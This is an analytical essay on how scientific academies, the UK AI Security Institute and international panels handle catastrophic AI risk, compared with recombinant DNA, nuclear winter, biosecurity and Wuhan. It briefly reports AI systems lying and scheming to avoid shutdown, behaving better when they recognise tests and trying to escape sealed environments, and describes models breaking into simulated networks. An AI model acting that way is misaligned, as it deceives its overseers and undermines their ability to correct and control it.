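All four academies responded to the summit in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. They wanted governments to address both immediate effects and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk", but proposed nothing specific to reduce that risk. They were firmer about near-term risks, which could "erode trust and hinder adoption" of useful technology. They welcomed the progress at Bletchley and offered experts from across the sciences and humanities to help governments watch for new risks.

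The academies' concern about trust was similar to the government's. In the discussion paper, officials had called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching" risk because it would deny people the technology's benefits. The academies and the government both treated safety partly as a condition for growth, as Tan Tieniu had in his 2018 lecture to China's legislators.

Smith and the four academies made these statements in late 2023, when AI agents still got stuck on simple tasks. Their caution was more reasonable then than it would be after the escapes and break-ins of 2026, and it would be unfair to treat the statements as their final position.

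### What the institute can do that an academy cannot

The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, differs from an academy most obviously in its access to AI models. It can test some of them before launch, while a committee that reads published research learns about a model's dangers only after someone else has found them. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

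The AI Security Institute also employs more than 100 technical staff to do this work full time. It has £66 million a year and can use some of the country's most powerful computers. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The Star, though many gave up far higher pay at AI companies. Money alone doesn't explain how the institute differs from an academy, since the US National Academy of Sciences spends more than three times the institute's annual budget on its programmes. The academy mostly organises the work of volunteers, who can read about and discuss experiments but rarely run any together.

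Permanent staff can also report repeatedly. Between 21 May and 8 June 2026, the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, announced a partnership with its Australian counterpart and released a new benchmark on how models answer questions about their identity. Its cyber tests that year show how much repeated reporting matters. For these tests, the institute builds simulated computer networks, called "ranges", that an AI system tries to break into.

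| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
| 13 April | The institute publishes its evaluation; Mythos is the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network |
| 13 May | A newer version of Mythos beats that network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unbeaten range in 3 of 10 |
| 24 June | The US National Academies release their rapid consultation on AI and cybersecurity |
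| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run |

The AI Security Institute published the first evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, six days after Anthropic's announcement. The test network requires a 32-step attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute described the December result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. This range had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the attack was $168.

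A full academy study could not have kept up. The US committee on AI and biology took nine months from its first briefing by officials to its published report. At that speed, a committee that started work on the day Anthropic announced Mythos would publish in January 2027, after the results in its early drafts had gone out of date at least twice. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Even at that rate, which the newest models then exceeded, task length would nearly quadruple during a nine-month study.

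Speed also carries risks, because readers can easily mistake a narrow test for a broad one. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wrote that the institute had warned in April that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the April result came from a small, weakly defended practice network, so it doesn't show that Mythos could do this. The December range was much harder, but it had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A slower committee with engineers from hospitals and power companies might be better at judging what such results mean for real networks.

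The tests also cannot show that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". Officials learn something definite when a test finds a dangerous ability, but if it finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have tried the right approach.

### An international report with no recommendations

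In his speech at the Royal Society, Sunak also proposed a global panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, inspired by the UN's climate panel. The UK government chose Bengio to chair the report, which a team of leading academics would write with advice from a panel of government representatives. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN joined the advisory panel's first meeting in early 2024. The AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat.

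The resulting International AI Safety Report draws on more than 100 experts and covers misuse and loss of control alongside more familiar harms. Governments nominate the advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains. This avoids the kind of line-by-line negotiation that governments conduct over the climate panel's summaries, but it also makes the text easier for them to disown.

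The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations. The US academies' committee on jobs worked under a similar rule, but its question was limited to the workforce, while Bengio's writers were asked about the dangers of general-purpose AI from the beginning. They could therefore discuss loss of control at length without having to agree on what governments should do about it. The Royal Society was among the organisations that reviewed the report. Reviewing is useful and academies do it well, but someone else has already chosen the subject and the writers by the time a reviewer sees a draft.

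### The UN panel's finding on catastrophic harm

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The UN secretary-general proposed its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, and the General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

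The two members from China have backgrounds in building and applying AI. Song Haitao heads an AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has worked on standards for robots. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, he signed a 2024 declaration urging countries to cooperate on AI risks. Neither is among the Chinese scientists best known for warning about extinction from AI, such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi.

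In its preliminary report, published on 6 July, the panel concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Bengio said this harm could come from AI acting on its own or from people misusing it. The panel cited laboratory cases of AI systems lying and scheming to avoid a shutdown, and of models behaving better during tests they recognised.

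The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it has the kind of mild wording that divided committees tend to settle on, which optimists and pessimists can both accept. But asking for a guarantee puts the burden of proof on the people who say AI is safe, where Huw Price thinks it belongs. The panel also backed its conclusion with observed behaviour that officials can check.

Like Bengio's other team, the panel may describe the science but not prescribe policy. The United States still called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's role. Because the United States objected to the panel's existence, no choice of members or wording could have resolved the objection.

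### Ministers and companies

Britain's approach created a permanent staff to work on extreme risks, but it also made that staff dependent on ministers. The institute survived Sunak's defeat in the July 2024 general election, and his Labour successors renamed it and presented its work differently. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began with the government's plans for AI-driven growth, then said they depended on managing the risks, especially to national security. A future minister who thinks the institute is slowing growth could cut its budget or change its priorities much more easily than redirect the Royal Society.

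Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models but had introduced none by January 2025. The institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026. Britain has therefore stayed at the third step on the scale of uptake, and the companies can stop cooperating whenever they like. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to stay on good terms with them, and that this wish was hard to avoid while the system was "purely voluntary".

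This dependence affects what the public learns. The institute often keeps its results private for security and commercial confidentiality, and it doesn't always disclose whether a company fixed the problems it found. Accounts of its access also differ. The Star reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how companies train their models, while the institute describes "privileged access" to the companies' development methods. Both accounts may be true if access varies between companies, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

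The people involved are also close to the industry. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, used to work at OpenAI. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after he joined the taskforce, at what turned out to be great personal cost. Sunak later became a paid adviser to Anthropic, according to the *Business Appointment Application* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs. Sunak's job is not evidence of a bargain in 2023, but anyone who suspects that AI companies had too much influence over British policy will mention it.

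The range of expertise is also narrower than an academy's. The taskforce's first advisory board had AI researchers, security officials, a technology investor and a family doctor, but no economist, lawyer or social scientist. The institute has since broadened its expertise, and one of its research directors is the cognitive neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Sunak had promised that it would examine social harms such as bias as well as the most extreme risks, but bias is not among the research areas it now highlights, although manipulation and social resilience are. The academies' complaint that extreme risks could crowd out other harms had some merit, at least inside the institute.

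### Do the newer bodies still need the academies?

Leung told TIME that only governments can legitimately make decisions about dangerous AI, because they represent the public. An academy can't claim to represent the public, since nobody outside it votes for its fellows. But it can claim a different kind of legitimacy because it can disagree with a minister in public, which the staff of a government department can rarely do.

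In 2023 the government used the Royal Society mostly as a place for meetings and speeches. Sunak began his address there by praising its role in the history of science, and the official event that week added scientific respectability to a summit that many people thought was dominated by companies. But when Hogarth wanted to show support for the new institute, he quoted Hassabis, Altman, Microsoft's president and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, not the academies, although they had welcomed the summit.

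The newer bodies also rely heavily on Bengio, who advised the taskforce, reviewed the discussion paper, leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He is a distinguished scientist and one of the few whom governments in both the West and the developing world seem to trust. But when the two international panels reach similar conclusions about catastrophe, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had led them. Britain's institute also supplied the first panel's secretariat. Similar institutes in Japan and elsewhere, and China's looser association, do not yet give governments a fully separate check because they work with many of the same companies and often with one another.

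An academy could appoint a few fellows and outside specialists with security clearance to examine the institute's unpublished tests, then report publicly on whether the evidence supports what ministers say about them. They wouldn't need to build a laboratory or work as fast as the institute, and a yearly review would be enough. The government would have to share the results with them, and the companies would probably have to agree to that.

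## What academies did with earlier catastrophic warnings

Britain's ministers bypassed their academies on AI, but governments have sometimes acted on an academy's warning about a disaster that had not yet happened. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and within two years the US government had issued safety rules for the field. Ten years after that request, another academy committee warned that a nuclear war might leave much of the Northern Hemisphere cold and dark, but American weapons policy hardly changed. The first committee had no better evidence than the second, but it asked for much less, and the agency that funded most of the experiments was willing to help.

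### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Yi (2025) traces much of the later alarm to the plans of two of Berg's graduate students. One of them, Janet Mertz, wanted to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

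Mertz described the idea at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called it a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the dispute. Berg gave up the experiment.

By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put working antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference asked the Academy to look into the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the Academy's president passed the request to Berg. Time's *Doomsday* described this as bouncing the problem "right back to the molecular biologists". Some members of Berg's committee were doing such experiments themselves,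 so they might have been expected to go easy on the field. Their involvement also meant that they were giving up their own work when they called for a halt.

The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or toxins, or link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. It did not estimate the danger and admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

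About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and agreed to restart most of the work. They still could not measure the risk, so they ranked experiments by their estimate of it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The scientists also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes. They called the rankings interim and expected to revise them upward or downward.

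NIH issued its rules in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH had the scientific authority to do this and was also the main funder of the research. A laboratory that ignored the rules therefore risked its grants. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against letting NIH regulate the field. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years because the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

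Fear of political intervention may have contributed to scientists' decision to limit recombinant DNA research, although participants tend to remember it as self-restraint. On the day NIH published its rules, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Grace's case study of Asilomar also considers the threat of legislation. Scientists who expected Congress to step in had good reason to write their own rules first. This threat is a weaker explanation for the 1974 letter, since most of the bills and town meetings that Fredrickson describes came after Asilomar.

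### Nuclear winter

The Academy had studied the long-term effects of nuclear war once before and missed the danger. Its 1975 report considered fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), an audit for Congress, notes that ozone loss was the only long-term effect the Academy then thought might be catastrophic worldwide.

In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued in a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that smoke from burning cities and forests could block the sun for weeks. That April, a panel at the US Academy that had met to discuss dust recognised that smoke might matter too and recommended a full study. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency then agreed to pay for it, according to *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the defense secretary's report to Congress (Weinberger, 1985).

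While the academy's committee was working, Carl Sagan and four colleagues published much more dramatic results and called the effect "nuclear winter". They calculated that even a 100-megaton war, which would use a tiny part of the world's arsenals, might cool the land by 36 to 72°F. Sagan hired a public relations firm and warned tens of millions of television viewers.

The 18 members of the academy committee included Birks, two of Sagan's co-authors, two retired vice-admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The chairman's letter in the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) explains that the committee was to study only the changes to the atmosphere, not what those changes would do to life on earth.

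The committee assumed a 6,500-megaton war, which would use about half the world's arsenals, and used values from the middle of the plausible range for factors such as the amount of smoke. It put no confidence in any specific figure but found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. GAO reported the drop in summer land temperatures as 50 to 77°F, probably because its auditors converted a drop of 10 to 25°C as though those were thermometer readings. The correct range would be 18 to 45°F.

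Some reviewers had wanted the committee to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee gave its reasons for refusing in a summary that Knox, a scientist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, circulated to colleagues (*The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, 1984). It said that with so much at stake, it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case, and that readers might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. This is one of the best answers any academy committee has given to the problem of missing evidence. Knox thought the report played down the uncertainty about fires, but was "relieved that the NAS report is as good as it is".

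The government was mostly unmoved. Weinberger told Congress that existing policy was still sound, because its aim had always been to prevent nuclear war through deterrence, and that missile defence might help. He also cited a Pentagon-funded study in which wildfires produced between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than Sagan's group had assumed, depending on the month. A member of the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told GAO that no new guidance was planned and that target planners counted only the immediate blast damage. When GAO discussed what the theory might mean for policy, the White House science office complained that GAO was giving the theory too much validity.

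Officials paid for research on nuclear winter, and spending rose from about $3.5 million in fiscal year 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986, according to GAO. Nuclear winter therefore reached the third step on the scale of uptake (staff and money) without reaching the second, because officials never wrote it into weapons policy. President Reagan called it "theoretically possible". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2022) include a 1988 government study that projected severe disruption of food supplies.

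Historians disagree about whether the warning achieved more than this. Lawrence Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy, according to a literature review by Knoblauch (2014). Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union, including with Mikhail Gorbachev. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said it increased his concern about the arms race. But Gorbachev also had to rescue a failing economy, and any credit belongs to the theory in general rather than to the academy committee's report, which came a year after Sagan had made the theory famous.

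The Academy's arms control committee also began meeting Soviet scientists in private in 1981 and had held eight meetings by April 1986, while keeping American officials informed. The meetings produced no public statements, so their influence is very hard to trace. Gottstein (2011) recalls in *The Amaldi Conferences* that when the Americans looked for European partners, the British and French academies apparently replied that they had no mandate for political questions.

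Interest in nuclear winter faded as the Cold War ended. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, also blame impractical remedies, the mixing of science with politics, and unresolved uncertainties. The most obvious remedy was to cut arsenals drastically. Critics objected that cuts would be hard to verify, that smaller arsenals might make nuclear war seem safer to fight, and that other countries might try to catch up with the superpowers.

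Congress ordered a new study in the defense authorization act for 2021. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), did no modelling of its own and stressed that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, funded the study through its contract with the National Academies. Scientists at those laboratories tend to expect mild effects and university scientists severe ones, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, and the committee mostly avoided saying whose work was more credible. The 1985 committee was willing to work through an example, even though it had far worse computers and much less research to draw on.

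### The Fink report

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice added a single immune gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and in 2002 a laboratory in New York announced that it had built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. The National Research Council asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink how to stop people from misusing this kind of research. Private foundations paid for the study, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which came out in October 2003 but is dated 2004.

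Fink's committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. It did not try to calculate the chance of an attack. It wanted to build on the system NIH had created in 1976 by having the bodies that already reviewed recombinant DNA work review these experiments too. It also asked for a national advisory board.

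The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, five months after the Fink report came out, but the board did not meet until the middle of 2005. The board proposed a system of oversight in 2007, but officials did not adopt one until 2012, after two NIH-funded teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board first advised the teams to withhold key details, then changed its mind in March 2012. That same month, the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. They had to look for seven kinds of experiment, and the list closely follows the one in the Fink report.

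The matching list is strong evidence that the committee influenced the policy's content, but much weaker evidence that it caused the policy, because the list had been available for more than eight years and officials acted only when the ferret experiments became a public scandal. Even the board's creation had other causes, since the anthrax letters had made bioterrorism a national priority before Fink's committee reported.

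*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues that the early NIH rules show scientists can regulate themselves, although later policies and a series of laboratory accidents suggest otherwise. But those rules dealt with an easier problem. In 1976 the main fear was that careful people might have an accident, whereas Fink's committee had to worry about people who would use published results to do harm.

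### The expert group in Wuhan

On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Local police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. China's National Health Commission sent two groups of experts to the city over the next ten days, but officials kept saying they had no clear evidence of spread between people.

The commission sent a third group on 18 January. Its leader was Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who had become famous during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Four of its six members belonged to one of the two national academies. The group visited Wuhan on 19 January and reported to the commission in Beijing that night. The next day Zhong said on national television that the virus was spreading between people and that a single patient had infected 14 medical workers. On 23 January the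 authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

Zhong could cite infections among hospital staff, so he did not need a model or a range of probabilities. His wording made it very hard for officials to wait for more evidence.

It is less clear that the group changed the leaders' minds. Thailand had reported the first case outside China on 13 January. The next day, on a closed conference call, the head of the health commission told provincial officials to prepare for the most serious challenge since SARS. The leaders may have wanted a doctor whom the public trusted to announce a change they were already considering. But a member of an earlier group later complained that people in Wuhan had not told the experts the truth, so it may have taken visitors of Zhong's standing to get the facts. Both explanations are probably partly right. This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about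 forecasts, because the academicians worked for the health commission rather than for their academies and the disaster had already begun.

### Comparing the four cases

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might help a warning lead to action.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear winter | Dangerous biology research | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event or demonstration | Partly: the technique worked, but nobody was harmed | No | Yes: mousepox and the anthrax letters | Yes: infected hospital staff |
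| Accepted way to estimate harm | No | No: the models were in dispute | No | Mostly: case counts and contact tracing |
| Cheap first step | Yes: postpone two kinds of experiment | Only more research | Yes: an advisory board | Yes for the announcement, no for the lockdown |
| Agency able to act | Yes: NIH | Yes, but it was the Pentagon | Partly: funders had no hold over private laboratories | Yes: health commission and central leaders |
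| Weak opposition from industry or the military | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| What the government did | Rules 23 months after the letter | Research money, no change in weapons policy | A board within months, rules for funded research after eight years | Lockdown three days after the public warning |

The government acted on recombinant DNA even though nobody could estimate the harm it might cause, so academies can prompt government action without such an estimate. Berg's committee and Fink's both gave officials a short list of experiments instead. An official can check whether a proposed experiment is on a list without judging how likely a catastrophe is.

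The nuclear winter warning lacked most of the conditions, so it is impossible to say which absence mattered most. The Pentagon was in an especially awkward position because it had paid for the study, would have had to change its plans if it accepted the results, and was in the middle of a large weapons build-up.

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and these cases cover at most four. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may be tempted to see weak opposition wherever a government acted. Famous successes are over-represented too. Participants and historians have written about Asilomar for fifty years, but few people write about warnings that committees cut from their drafts. People know about the Academy's failure to consider smoke in 1975 only because other scientists soon considered smoke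 themselves. A warning can also succeed without being correct, as the one about recombinant DNA mostly did.

### Applying the conditions to AI

AI-assisted cyberattack meets most of the five conditions. The AI Security Institute has shown repeatedly that models can break into its test networks, and companies can count breaches and add up some of the losses. Cheap first steps include fixing known flaws faster and letting defenders use new models before attackers can. Most large governments have a computer security agency. Opposition is harder to judge, because armed forces and intelligence services want these abilities for themselves. An academy should have little trouble getting officials to listen, as the US academies' consultation on the subject suggests, but officials can already see the danger without its help.

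Biological misuse looks more like the problem Fink's committee faced. Scientists have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody has used it to start an epidemic, and experts have no agreed way to estimate the chance that someone will. The first steps are fairly cheap. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA, and developers can keep the most dangerous material out of training data, as China's Framework 2.0 recommends. Enforcement is the weak point. NIH could control gene splicing in 1976 because the laboratories depended on its grants, but a company that trains AI models can ignore NIH. If the earlier case is any guide, governments will set up advisory bodies quickly but delay rules until something frightening happens.

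Loss of control has more in common with nuclear winter. There is no accepted way to estimate the harm, and the companies and armed forces that would have to slow down are powerful and afraid of their rivals. In most countries, no agency has clear authority to make them stop. But scientists can watch an AI agent try to escape from a sealed test environment, whereas they could not stage a small nuclear war to test their models. Officials can also examine several real incidents from 2026.

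How much anyone loses by taking the first step depends on what an academy asks for. Berg and his colleagues could pause two kinds of experiment because few laboratories were ready to do them and none would lose a market by waiting. An AI company that stops training its best models may lose customers and staff to a competitor within months. An academy letter calling for a general halt would therefore probably achieve as little as the calls for drastic cuts in nuclear weapons did.

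A narrower letter might do better. An academy could name a few experiments, such as letting an AI system redesign its successor without human review, and ask developers to postpone them until they can better contain the results. It could match levels of protection to rough levels of risk, as the scientists did at Asilomar, and promise to revise these levels every year. The academy would also need an equivalent of NIH, a government body that controls something developers want. Most governments' closest equivalents to NIH grants are public contracts and access to state-funded computers, though these give them less power over a rich company than a grant gave NIH over a university laboratory.
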